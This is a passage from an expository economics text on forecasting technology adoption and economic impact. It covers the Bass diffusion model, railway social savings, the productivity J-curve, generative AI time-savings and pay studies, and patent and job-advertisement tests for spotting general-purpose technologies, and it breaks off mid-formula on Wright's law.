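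Forecasters can also use official plans to set the ceiling. Bunea and colleagues studied solar power in 26 countries but could estimate m directly in only a few, so they used government targets instead. This kept the model from producing absurd results, but governments can raise their targets, which reflect policy more than demand.

Similar products are another source of evidence. DecisionPro, a marketing software company, lists analogies and surveys of buyers' intentions as ways to set the Bass model's parameters without sales records. The forecast depends heavily on the analogy chosen. In the Bass model, new purchases peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch. With the values that Libai and colleagues fitted to American data, the peak comes after about 7 years for online banking, 13 for mobile phones and 23 for cable television. Someone launching a new online service in 2004 could have justified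 using any of the three as an analogy.

A growth rate borrowed from a similar product can help to estimate an adoption curve's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated 500 sets of five noisy measurements, all taken before the inflection point of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The test favoured the method because they had assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value. They also warn that any single estimate would be much less certain than the average.

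When there is no outside evidence, one suggestion is to treat an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, because early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level. For transistors in 1955, that would have meant a ceiling of 7.3 million a year, but by March 1956 factories were already producing at an annual rate of nine million. The rule is a sensible default, but the Catalan data and Bemmaor and Lee's right-skewed cases show that an early estimate can also be too high.

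Forecasters can also report how uncertain they are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*, a 1982 paper, proposed a way to calculate approximate standard errors for the Bass model. These errors are useful, but they assume that the curve has the right shape and that the ceiling will not change, which is why the first Catalan wave came with a margin of only 0.4. A range of plausible ceilings shows the uncertainty better. In the worked example, a forecaster with two years of data should have given a range of 18 to 57 per cent for penetration in the sixth year.

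### Users who leave

The standard models assume that adopters never stop. This is reasonable for a refrigerator, but people cancel subscriptions and abandon online services. Libai and colleagues added a rate of leaving, δ, to the Bass model. If N is the number of current users, then

N′ = p(m − N) + q(1 − δ)(N/m)(m − N) − δN

The last term removes people who leave each year. In the model, they return to the pool of possible users and are as likely to join as anyone else in it. The number of users levels off when arrivals equal departures, which happens at roughly N = m(1 − δ/(q(1 − δ))) because p is small. For mobile phones, with a δ of 8 per cent and a q of 0.482, this is 82 per cent of the potential market.

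Libai and colleagues compared the two models' ceilings for three American services. They took the rates at which customers left from their own analysis for mobile phones and from industry sources for the other two.

| Service | Users leaving each year | Ceiling, Bass model (million) | Ceiling, allowing for leavers (million) | Bass model too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, 1984–2004 | 8% | 209.1 | 254.8 | 18% |
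| Cable television, 1961–2004 | 16.5% | 74.7 | 144.9 | 48% |
| Online banking, 1994–2003 | 16% | 42.9 | 55.3 | 22% |

The Bass ceiling column estimates how many people will use the service at once if customers keep leaving at the same rate, and the other column gives the larger number who might ever use it. A company forecasting its subscriptions needs the Bass ceiling, which it can raise by keeping more of its customers. Libai and colleagues calculate that American online banking would gain about 8.9 million users if the rate of leaving fell from 16 to 5 per cent.

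The cable television result shows why even a better model needs checking against outside evidence. The United States had only about 112 million households in 2004, so a potential market of 145 million is hard to believe. The rate of leaving may be too high, for instance because it includes families who cancelled when they moved and signed up again at their new address.

A curve fitted to surveys of current generative AI use would estimate how many people will be using it at any given time, not how many will ever try it.

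## Does rapid adoption mean a large economic effect?

A diffusion curve, even one with the right ceiling, forecasts only how many people will use a technology. The technology's economic effect also depends on how much of their work they do with it, how much they gain from each use, and whether they reorganise their work around it. Early data usually cover the number of users well and the amount of use roughly, but contain little about gains and almost nothing about reorganisation.

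### From users to output

For a technology that saves working time, three of these quantities multiply:

share of all hours saved = share of workers who use it × share of their hours they use it for × time saved per hour of use

Suppose 90 per cent of workers use a tool for 1 per cent of their hours, and each hour of use saves six minutes. This saves 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.09 per cent of all working time. Now suppose 2 per cent of workers use a second tool for half their hours, and each hour of use saves an hour. This saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 1, or 1 per cent. The second tool saves about eleven times as much time, but it would rank far below the first in an adoption survey because it has one forty-fifth as many users.

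Only a few telephone companies ever bought undersea optical cable, but it increased the number of calls a transatlantic cable could carry almost 300-fold.

The numbers in the formula change when a firm reorganises. A faster tool saves staff time on the tasks they already do. If the firm then redesigns the work, staff may use the tool for more of their hours and gain more from each hour. Gains measured in the first years may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

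### Social saving

Robert Fogel compared American railways with canals and wagons using the social saving, which is the extra cost of doing the same work with the next best technology. If c₁ is the cost per unit with the new technology, c₀ the cost per unit with the alternative and Q the amount of work done, the social saving is (c₀ − c₁) × Q.

Suppose a railway carries 10 million tonnes of grain a year at $2 a tonne, in a country with an annual output of $1 billion. If barges could carry the grain for $3 a tonne, the railway saves $10 million a year, or 1 per cent of output. If the only alternative is wagons at $12 a tonne, it saves $100 million, or 10 per cent. The railway's adoption data would be identical in both cases because it carries the same traffic.

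The formula overstates the saving when the alternative is expensive, because people would ship less without the railway. If farmers would send only 4 million of the 10 million tonnes by wagon, they would lose $10 a tonne on those, or $40 million. On the other 6 million they would lose between nothing and $10 a tonne. If those losses were spread evenly, they would average $5 a tonne, and the total loss would be $70 million instead of $100 million. The formula also leaves out the inventions that a railway prompts, which tends to make its estimate too low.

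### Fast spread and small effects

How fast a product spreads is no better a guide to its effect than how many people use it. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, collected American data on 18 products, mostly household goods. The times below are calculated from the speeds they report.

| Product | First sold | Years to reach 10% of households | Years from 10% to 50% |
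|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorder | 1965 | 19 | 5 |
| Car | 1898 | 17 | 11 |
| Refrigerator | 1918 | 13 | 11 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 11 | 14 |
| Washing machine | 1904 | 26 | 35 |

The video recorder went from 10 to 50 per cent of households in less than half the time that either the car or the computer took, but few people would consider it more important than they are. Early adoption speed also did not predict later speed. The computer was the fastest of the five technologies to reach 10 per cent, but it then spread more slowly than the car.

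Woo and Magee found that products spread faster when the technology inside them was improving faster. A product can improve quickly at a job that matters little, which helps explain why adoption speed is a poor measure of importance. Their sample includes only products that reached more than half their market, so it cannot be used to estimate how often products that spread quickly at first then stalled.

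Comparisons between countries show a clearer link between adoption and income. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. The paper estimates that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. They attribute much of the twentieth century's widening income gap to this difference in intensity.

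These studies compare how much different countries gain from a given technology, not how much different technologies matter. Income also affects adoption, because rich countries can afford more machines, so the estimates depend on the model that Comin and his colleagues used to separate cause from effect. If faster spread meant a larger effect, the quick spread of recent technologies should have raised growth. Smartphones reached most Americans during the 2010s, but output per hour grew only 1.5 per cent a year from 2005 to 2022, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026).

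### Electric motors and computers

Some technologies with small early effects had large ones later. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case, the electrification of factories, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A nineteenth-century factory ran on one steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and the whole system turned even when only a few machines were working.

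Many factory owners who adopted electricity first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. This meant rebuilding, which was not worth the cost while the old factory was still usable. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by about 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply during the 1920s. A count of electrified factories would not have distinguished those with a single large motor from those with a motor for each machine.

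Computers followed a similar course. In 1984 a quarter of American workers already used computers at work, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour grew by 3.3 per cent a year from 1996 to 2004, according to the San Francisco Fed, before growth slowed to 1.5 per cent. By the end of those nine years, output per hour was about 17 per cent higher than it would have been at the slower rate, though not all of that difference came from computers.

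The acceleration thus began about 12 years after a quarter of workers had started using the technology. Generative AI reached that level in 2024, so the same interval would put its acceleration in the mid-2030s. Two cases cannot establish a standard delay, however. Economists also remember electricity and the computer because their gains did arrive, and rarely draw parallels with technologies whose effects stayed small.

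### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can also miss gains that are already under way. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this happens with general-purpose technologies because these technologies need so much complementary investment. Firms have to retrain workers, rewrite software and redesign their operations. Accountants record most of this as a cost, although it creates lasting value.

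The argument concerns total factor productivity, which economists calculate as a remainder:

growth in output = capital's share × growth in capital + labour's share × growth in labour + growth in total factor productivity

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make $10 million of goods a year. In the first year it takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around a new technology. Sales fall to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. But if the redesign is worth the $1 million of goods the ten workers would otherwise have made, true productivity has not changed.

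Later all 100 workers return to production and make $11 million of goods. Statisticians see 10 per cent more output than at the start with no more labour or recorded capital, so they count the whole increase as higher productivity. But part of it is a return on the earlier investment. If such an asset has to earn 20 per cent a year to cover its wear and a normal profit, $200,000 of the extra $1 million is that return, and true productivity has risen by 8 per cent. Measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, and a plot of the error over time is shaped like a J. The error disappears once the firm's hidden investment and its stock of hidden assets settle at steady levels.

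Since firms do not report these assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate them from share prices. If a dollar of computer equipment is associated with more than a dollar of market value, they infer that investors are also valuing the training and reorganisation that came with it. Most of the effect they found came from software, and a smaller part from computer hardware. After adjusting for these assets, the level of total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017, according to the later version of the paper's abstract.

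That gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year between the two dates. Growth in output per hour slowed by 1.8 points after 2004, so hidden investment could explain only about a sixth of the slowdown. The method also assumes that investors value firms correctly, which they did not do with internet companies in 1999. For AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small but growing effect in a study that predates ChatGPT.

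### The arithmetic for generative AI

In November 2024 Bick and colleagues asked people who used generative AI for work how many extra hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without it. Each answer is an estimate of the social saving for one person's job, based on the worker's own guess about working without AI. Of those who had used it in the previous week, a third said an hour or less and a fifth said four hours or more.

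Users saved an average of 5.4 per cent of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. About 26 per cent of workers were users, so the saving across all workers was 0.054 × 0.26, or 1.4 per cent of hours.

Converting saved hours into output takes two more steps. First, users earn more than average, so weighting the saved hours by wages raises the 1.4 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Second, labour is only one input to production, so Bick and colleagues multiply by 0.57, labour's share of costs in the kind of work AI can affect, and get a potential productivity gain of 1.1 per cent. They took the 0.57 from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) also multiplies three numbers and arrives at 0.7 per cent.

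| | Share of work affected, weighted by wages | Gain on that work | Labour's share | Potential productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | 5.7% (survey of actual use) | 33% (implied by reported savings) | 0.57 | 1.1% |
| Acemoglu | 4.6% (expert assessment of tasks) | 27% (experiments) | 0.57 | 0.7% |

The two estimates are close in size, but Acemoglu's 0.7 per cent is the total gain he expected over ten years, whereas the other reflects use two years after ChatGPT's launch. By late 2024, workers were already using generative AI for a larger share of their work than he had assumed for the whole decade. His method would therefore now give a larger total, unless people use AI for tasks where it gains them little.

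A higher number of users may add little to the time saved. Bick and colleagues revised their estimate of generative AI adoption in late 2024 upwards, but the estimated saving for that quarter stayed at 1.4 per cent of work hours in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series the St. Louis Fed publishes on FRED. This is probably because most of the added users used it only occasionally.

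By the second quarter of 2026 the time saved had reached 2.2 per cent of all hours. Scaling up the earlier productivity estimate of 1.1 per cent in proportion gives a potential gain of about 1.7 per cent, an increase of roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. Fogel's upper limit for the railways was 5 per cent of output, some sixty years after the first American lines opened. If all the saved time became output, generative AI had reached about a third of that in under four years.

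Some of the time workers save with AI probably does not lead to more output. Bick and colleagues point out that workers whose employers do not know they use AI may take the saved time as leisure, which makes them better off. Workers may also misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. Their answers imply a productivity gain of 33 per cent for each hour of use, close to the 27 per cent average in experiments. This suggests that the answers are not wildly wrong, but the experiments covered only a few kinds of task.

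The survey could also miss large gains. Its highest answer option is "more than 4" hours, so it would record a programmer whose AI agent did three days' work much like a colleague who saved five hours. This limit matters more as AI systems complete longer tasks on their own. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of hours in which workers used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent between 2024 and mid-2026. The time saved was about a third of those hours at both dates, although the models had become far more capable. Either people were using better models for much the same tasks, or the cap on answers hid the improvement.

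The arithmetic also leaves out new inventions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note that AI is already speeding up research. Their examples include OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and AlphaFold, which researchers use to study proteins. Few people do such work, so it barely affects a survey of hours saved, but its results could eventually matter more than all the saved hours.

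### Pay, hours and productivity so far

The most detailed study of actual outcomes is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), which surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots were expected to matter most, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. The study compared how pay changed after ChatGPT's launch for workers who adopted chatbots and for similar workers who did not.

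Adoption made no measurable difference to earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. This held even for daily users and for those who reported large time savings. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or dismiss workers at different rates from others.

The work itself did change. About 17 per cent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers promoted them, compared with about 8 per cent where employers did not. These tasks included checking AI output and writing policies on AI use. Where employers encouraged use and provided tools and training, 93 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work, compared with about 40 per cent where employers did none of these. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than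 for other employed workers. There were too few of them to change average earnings noticeably, and people who switch jobs successfully may differ in other ways from people who stay.

Productivity may have risen even though pay did not change. Employers may have kept the gains or passed them on to customers, and 85 per cent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. But if generative AI had saved users 5 per cent of their time and employers had raised their pay accordingly, the study would have detected the difference.

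By contrast, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose after ChatGPT's launch in occupations whose tasks are highly exposed to language models. However, workers in exposed occupations do not necessarily use the models, and these occupations can change for other reasons. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but that firms adopting chatbots did not account for the fall. Adoption may likewise not explain the rise in earnings.

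Executives also report little effect so far. In an early 2026 paper, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three, or just under 0.5 per cent a year. That is close to the 0.4 percentage points a year implied by the workers' time savings, although the two surveys covered different people and used different questions.

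American productivity is growing faster, but not clearly because of AI. According to the San Francisco Fed, output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026, one percentage point faster than from 2005 to 2022. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of 2.1 per cent for the latest year. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the faster growth mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

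Total factor productivity gives weaker evidence of a large effect. It rose by 1.1 per cent over the four quarters to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page, but fell by 0.4 per cent after an adjustment for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. Output per hour can rise when firms buy more equipment, and they have been spending heavily on data centres. Total factor productivity subtracts the contribution of that equipment.

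### A delay or a small technology?

It is hard to tell from early results whether a technology's benefits are delayed or will stay modest, as two versions of a paper by Humlum and Vestergaard show. The first, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, described the economic impacts as minimal. The 2026 version uses the same two surveys and again finds no effect on pay and hours, but compares this result to the trough of a productivity J-curve.

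The productivity statistics are just as ambiguous. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of fast growth. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate is 57 per cent based on output per hour and 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. The results were similarly unclear with data ending in 1997, although the productivity boom had already begun. Output per hour again gave the higher probability. This shows that an unclear signal can come early in a boom, but not how often it does. A wasteful investment boom would also raise output per hour and leave total factor productivity flat.

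The J-curve explanation has the same weakness. It predicts low measured productivity while firms invest, but measured productivity would also be low if the technology did not repay the investment. A fairer test is to look for complementary investment and check whether the firms that made it are doing better.

Firms are investing in generative AI, with training programmes and new tasks in Denmark and data centres in the United States, but better results are hard to find. Danish workplaces that combined encouragement, tools and training saw no more change in employment or pay than others, which is evidence against the idea that complementary investment was all firms lacked. But the records stop in December 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release, and factory owners needed far longer than that to reorganise around the electric motor.

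Company statements about AI and productivity have not shifted either. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to classify sentences from 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. About 95 per cent of the sentences linking AI to productivity concerned future gains, compared with about three-quarters of other sentences on productivity. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. If the benefits were arriving, more executives should have been claiming them, since they have a strong incentive to report gains to investors.

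The evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that generative AI has had a modest economic effect so far, with saved time adding perhaps 1 to 2 per cent to output at most. The later effect remains uncertain. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely, mainly because AI is spreading widely, improving quickly and prompting further inventions. A better test would compare output per worker at firms that did and did not adopt AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could not make that comparison because their Danish records included company revenue only up to 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

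## Can a general-purpose technology be recognised early?

Productivity statistics cannot yet show whether generative AI's benefits are late or small, so some economists look instead for the traits of a general-purpose technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that some innovations raise productivity growth only while adoption is spreading, whereas general-purpose technologies, and inventions that change how people invent, have much longer-lasting effects.

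### Technical traits or economic effects

The idea of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. The three criteria that economists usually draw from it (wide use, continued improvement and further inventions) reinforce one another. A better microchip makes new products worth inventing, and those products enlarge the market for better chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg warned that if the technology's makers and the firms that build on it deal only at arm's length, both will innovate "too little, too late", partly because neither can easily forecast what the other will do.

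Some economists define these technologies by their effects instead. Jovanovic and Rousseau require a new method to be "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact", which nobody can confirm until the impact has occurred.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, define general-purpose technologies by six technical traits. The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, makes many further inventions possible, and enables some that change society. It has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude. They leave growth out of the definition so that economists can still ask whether such technologies always raise it. Their example is the laser, which they say has all six traits. Astronomers, shops and hospitals use it, but it fitted into the existing economy without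 the upheaval electricity caused.

The requirement that there be no close substitutes addresses an objection from the historian Alexander Field, who pointed out that felt-tip pens also have many uses. It excludes felt-tip pens because a pencil would do for most of those uses.

Technical traits also take time to appear, and the ability to change society is itself an effect. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify as a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, but that when it began to qualify is arguable. In their account, the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology was obvious early, whereas the computer and the internet were surprises. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential but never became efficient enough to spread. A forecaster looking for these traits early would therefore have picked some technologies that disappointed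 and missed the computer and the internet.

### Patent citations

An inventor applying for a patent must cite the earlier patents on which the invention builds. If patents in many fields cite the same invention, it has probably been useful to many kinds of inventor. The generality index measures this:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is the share of citations from one field. Suppose a patent has ten citations, five from computing, three from medicine and two from transport. Its generality is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. If all ten came from computing, its generality would be 0, and if they came from ten different fields, it would be 0.9.

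Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, point out that the index is biased downward when a patent has few citations. A patent with two citations can score at most 0.5, however useful it is. They correct for this by multiplying the index by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations, which raises the 0.62 above to 0.69. After the correction, though, a patent with two citations can score only 0 or 1, so the index is not very informative for recent inventions, which usually have few citations.

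The score also depends on where the patent office draws the boundaries between fields. Ten citations spread evenly over five classes give 0.8, but the score would be 0 if the office merged those classes. The US system divides organic chemistry into many classes and gives some branches of physics only one, which makes chemical inventions look more general. Hall and Trajtenberg therefore calculated the index with five different classifications. Among highly cited patents, the version based on US patent classes had a correlation of only 0.14 with the version based on the industries likely to use the invention.

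One study started from nearly three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999 and concentrated on the 780 most highly cited. Generality alone did not identify computing as a general-purpose technology. Under each of the five classifications used to measure it, at most two of the 20 most general patents were in computers and communications, while between six and ten were in chemicals.

Growth in patenting was a better guide, but it also produced false positives. The ten fastest-growing patent classes of 1975–83 were all branches of computing or data processing. In 1983–92, however, the fastest-growing class was superconductors, at 22 per cent a year. In the 1990s the top ten included foundation garments, a class with 37 patents in 1999.

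Hall and Trajtenberg got the expected answer only when they combined measures. They chose patents in the top fifth of the 780 on all three measures of generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and growth in their patent class. Of the 20 that passed, 18 concerned information and communications technology, mostly software and online transactions. The other two were a process for dissolving polymers and an absorbable surgical suture. Hall and Trajtenberg called the exercise "a qualified success". But people already knew by 2004 that computing was important, and they had settled on this combination after finding that the separate measures contradicted one another. Their result shows that a known general-purpose technology leaves traces in patents, but using those traces to find an unknown one is harder.

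Citations also take years to arrive, on average 8.7 years for all patents and 13.5 years for the highly cited ones. One Siemens patent on computer architecture, filed in 1976, had almost no citations until it expired in 1994, and then received more than 200. Average generality appeared to fall steeply for patents filed from about 1993 because later inventors had not yet had time to cite them.

The index even failed on electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Moser and Nicholas studied citations made between 1976 and 2002 to patents from the 1920s, and found that electrical inventions scored lower than chemical and mechanical ones. Bekar and colleagues blame the measure. A household appliance needs electricity, but its patent need not cite any electrical invention, and many elements of the factory layouts that electric motors made possible were never patented.

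### Nanotechnology, a forecast made before the outcome

Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2007), in *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, tried the patent test while the answer was still unknown. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. Since few inventors patented any before the 1990s, Youtie and colleagues used patents from 1990 to 1993, which had had time to collect citations. They compared these with computer patents, as an example of a general-purpose technology, and with drug patents, as an example of an important technology that is not one. These are the figures for 1990:

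| | Patents | Generality, US classes | Generality, international classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 287 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Computers | 1,961 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Drugs | 2,188 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Over the four years and three classifications, nanotechnology scored higher than drugs in all twelve comparisons and higher than computers in ten. Youtie and colleagues took this as limited evidence of wide use. They also checked the early scores of computer software, an older general-purpose technology. Software patents from 1975 to 1979 averaged 0.63 to 0.68, against 0.49 for all patents. But those scores depend on later citations, so nobody could have calculated them in 1979.

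So far the forecast looks like a false positive. Nanotechnology has found uses, but in American job advertisements in 2019 it was still one of the technologies concentrated in the fewest industries. The patent test may have favoured it, since Youtie and colleagues themselves warn that the test can favour fields close to science, such as chemicals, whatever their economic effect.

Some theorists think a forecast can affect whether a technology spreads. In a model by Helpman and Trajtenberg that Youtie and colleagues describe, inventors develop complementary products only if they expect the core technology to spread, and it spreads only if they develop them. Youtie and colleagues saw signs of this shared expectation for nanotechnology in new journals, trade associations and a 2003 Act of Congress. The expectation was evidently not enough to make nanotechnology spread quickly.

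Deciding which patents to count is another difficulty. A keyword search found 12,553 US nanotechnology patents from 1983 to 2005, while the patent office's own category contained 2,639. Counts of AI patents differ even more. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of identifying AI patents granted from 1990 to 2019. The smallest set had 54,000 patents and the largest 595,000, and only 1.4 per cent of all the patents identified appeared in all four sets. AI patenting slowed in recent years according to two of the methods and accelerated according to the other two.

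All four definitions gave results consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology, so that conclusion is more robust than the trend. The strength of the evidence varied, and patents found by keyword had the highest growth and generality. Hötte and colleagues note that these keywords came from themes that had become dominant over the previous decade, such as neural networks. The keyword definition therefore favours branches of AI that succeeded, which makes AI look more successful.

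Machine learning might shorten the wait for citations. Menon, Chai and colleagues, in *Using Machine Learning to Predict High-Impact General Technologies*, trained models on the text of patents and on bibliographic data. The models identified 80 of the 100 most general patents in a sample they were not trained on. A model that used only the abstracts outperformed others that used many indicators of patent quality. This suggests that a patent's text contains early clues to who will cite it. But the models predict the generality index, so they share its faults, including its low score for electricity.

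### Job advertisements

Firms usually have to hire people who understand a technology before they can patent or sell anything based on it. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, therefore looked at the skills requested in 202 million online job advertisements in the United States between 2010 and 2019. They compared 21 technologies that the research firm Gartner had listed as emerging since 1995, and measured how widely each had spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a technology appears evenly across industries and 1 if it appears in only one.

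| Criterion | Measure | Machine learning in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Evenness of all its advertisements across industries | Fifth |
| Continued improvement | Number of advertisements for research jobs | First |
| Continued improvement | Research jobs as a share of its advertisements | Over 10%, unlike the other widely used technologies |
| Further inventions | Evenness of its research jobs across industries | First |

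Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that machine learning, together with related fields such as data science, was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. They found that cloud computing and robotics had some of the traits, while blockchain, 3D printing and nanotechnology looked unlikely to qualify in their current form. They published this nine months before ChatGPT appeared, and so before the mass adoption of generative AI, but many economists already expected machine learning to be important.

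The same method would have missed machine learning in 2010, when its job advertisements came from few industries. Its commercial potential became clear only in 2012, after an image recognition competition. Only telecommunications, which was already mature, stood out in 2010. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore do not rule out quantum computing, which ranked near the bottom in 2019 but may be at too early a stage for the method to detect its potential.

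Goldfarb and colleagues also found that their advertisement measures helped to predict the number of patents five years later, even after allowing for earlier patenting. The measures also helped to predict how many fields those patents covered, but less strongly, and that link disappeared at six years. The test does cover a period of time, but it only checks one indicator against another. The researchers acknowledge that they had no agreed standard to check against and no threshold above which a technology counts as general-purpose, so they could only rank technologies against one another.

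Job advertisements do not prove that firms hire anyone or use the technology. For generative AI, *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that industries that mention it often in job advertisements also mention it often in earnings calls. This is some reassurance, though fashion could inflate both.

### Tasks that AI could do

Another approach is to assess what a technology could do instead of who is using it. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated the tasks that make up American occupations. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, either on its own or with additional software. Both people and the language model GPT-4 rated the tasks.

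Suppose a language model could speed up four of an occupation's 20 tasks on its own and eight more with additional software. The share of tasks exposed is 20 per cent if only the first group counts and 60 per cent if both groups count in full. The main score gives the second group half weight, which makes the share 40 per cent.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of 19 per cent. They concluded that language models have the traits of general-purpose technologies, but did not forecast when people would adopt them. The estimates depend heavily on software that does not yet exist. In a later version of the paper, language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in only 1.8 per cent of jobs. With current and likely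 future software, the share was 46 per cent.

The forecast of wide exposure, made within months of ChatGPT's release, has held up reasonably well. Bick and colleagues later found substantial use in most occupations. Exposure also helps predict which workers use AI. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compared a similar index with the answers of 5,762 workers. Those in the most exposed occupations were about 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI than those in the least exposed. Adjusting for workers' use of other workplace technology reduced the gap to 15 points, so about a third of it reflected general technology use.

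Measures of AI exposure agree for some occupations but not others. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) finds that programmers, market research analysts and financial analysts score high both in theory and in actual use of the chatbot Claude. Data entry clerks and information security analysts also have high Claude use, but the paper's evidence-based scores for them are lower than those of Eloundou and colleagues.

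Some comparisons between exposure and use are partly circular. Massenkoff and McCrory's index of observed exposure combines records of Claude conversations with the earlier theoretical scores, so it is bound to agree with those scores to some extent. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, the index sets a task to zero if Claude users rarely ask for it or if its theoretical score is below 0.5, which rules out about 44 per cent of tasks. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) also objects to using such hybrid scores as independent evidence of adoption.

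Researchers also disagree about what people do with AI. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reports that the most common 5 per cent of tasks account for 19 per cent of generative AI use in Bick and colleagues' survey, but 57 per cent in chatbot records. An exposure score can therefore agree with one measure of use but not the other. A systematic review cited in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) found that different methods of measuring exposure often lead to contradictory conclusions.

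### Falling costs

Continued improvement is the easiest of the three criteria to measure early, because a product has a price from the day it goes on sale. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubled. Economists have since applied Wright's law to many products:

cost = c₁ × x^(−b)

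Here x is cumulative output, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b is the speed of learning. Each doubling of output multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling when b is 0.32. The price of silicon transistors fell by about 29 per cent per doubling, which gives a b of about 0.49.

Using Wright's law to predict a product's cost in a given year requires a forecast of how many units people will buy. Suppose cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. If cumulative output doubles every year, the product will cost 11 per cent of its present price in ten years, but if it doubles every five years, the product will cost 64 per cent. Any error in the adoption forecast therefore carries over into the cost forecast.

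A simpler rule, which generalises Moore's law for microchips, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The two rules give the same forecast if cumulative output grows at a steady rate. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested the simpler one on 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They went back to past dates, made forecasts using only the data available by then, and compared the results with what happened. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock of typical size σ. A forecaster who estimates the trend from m past changes then makes an error τ years ahead with a variance of

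σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

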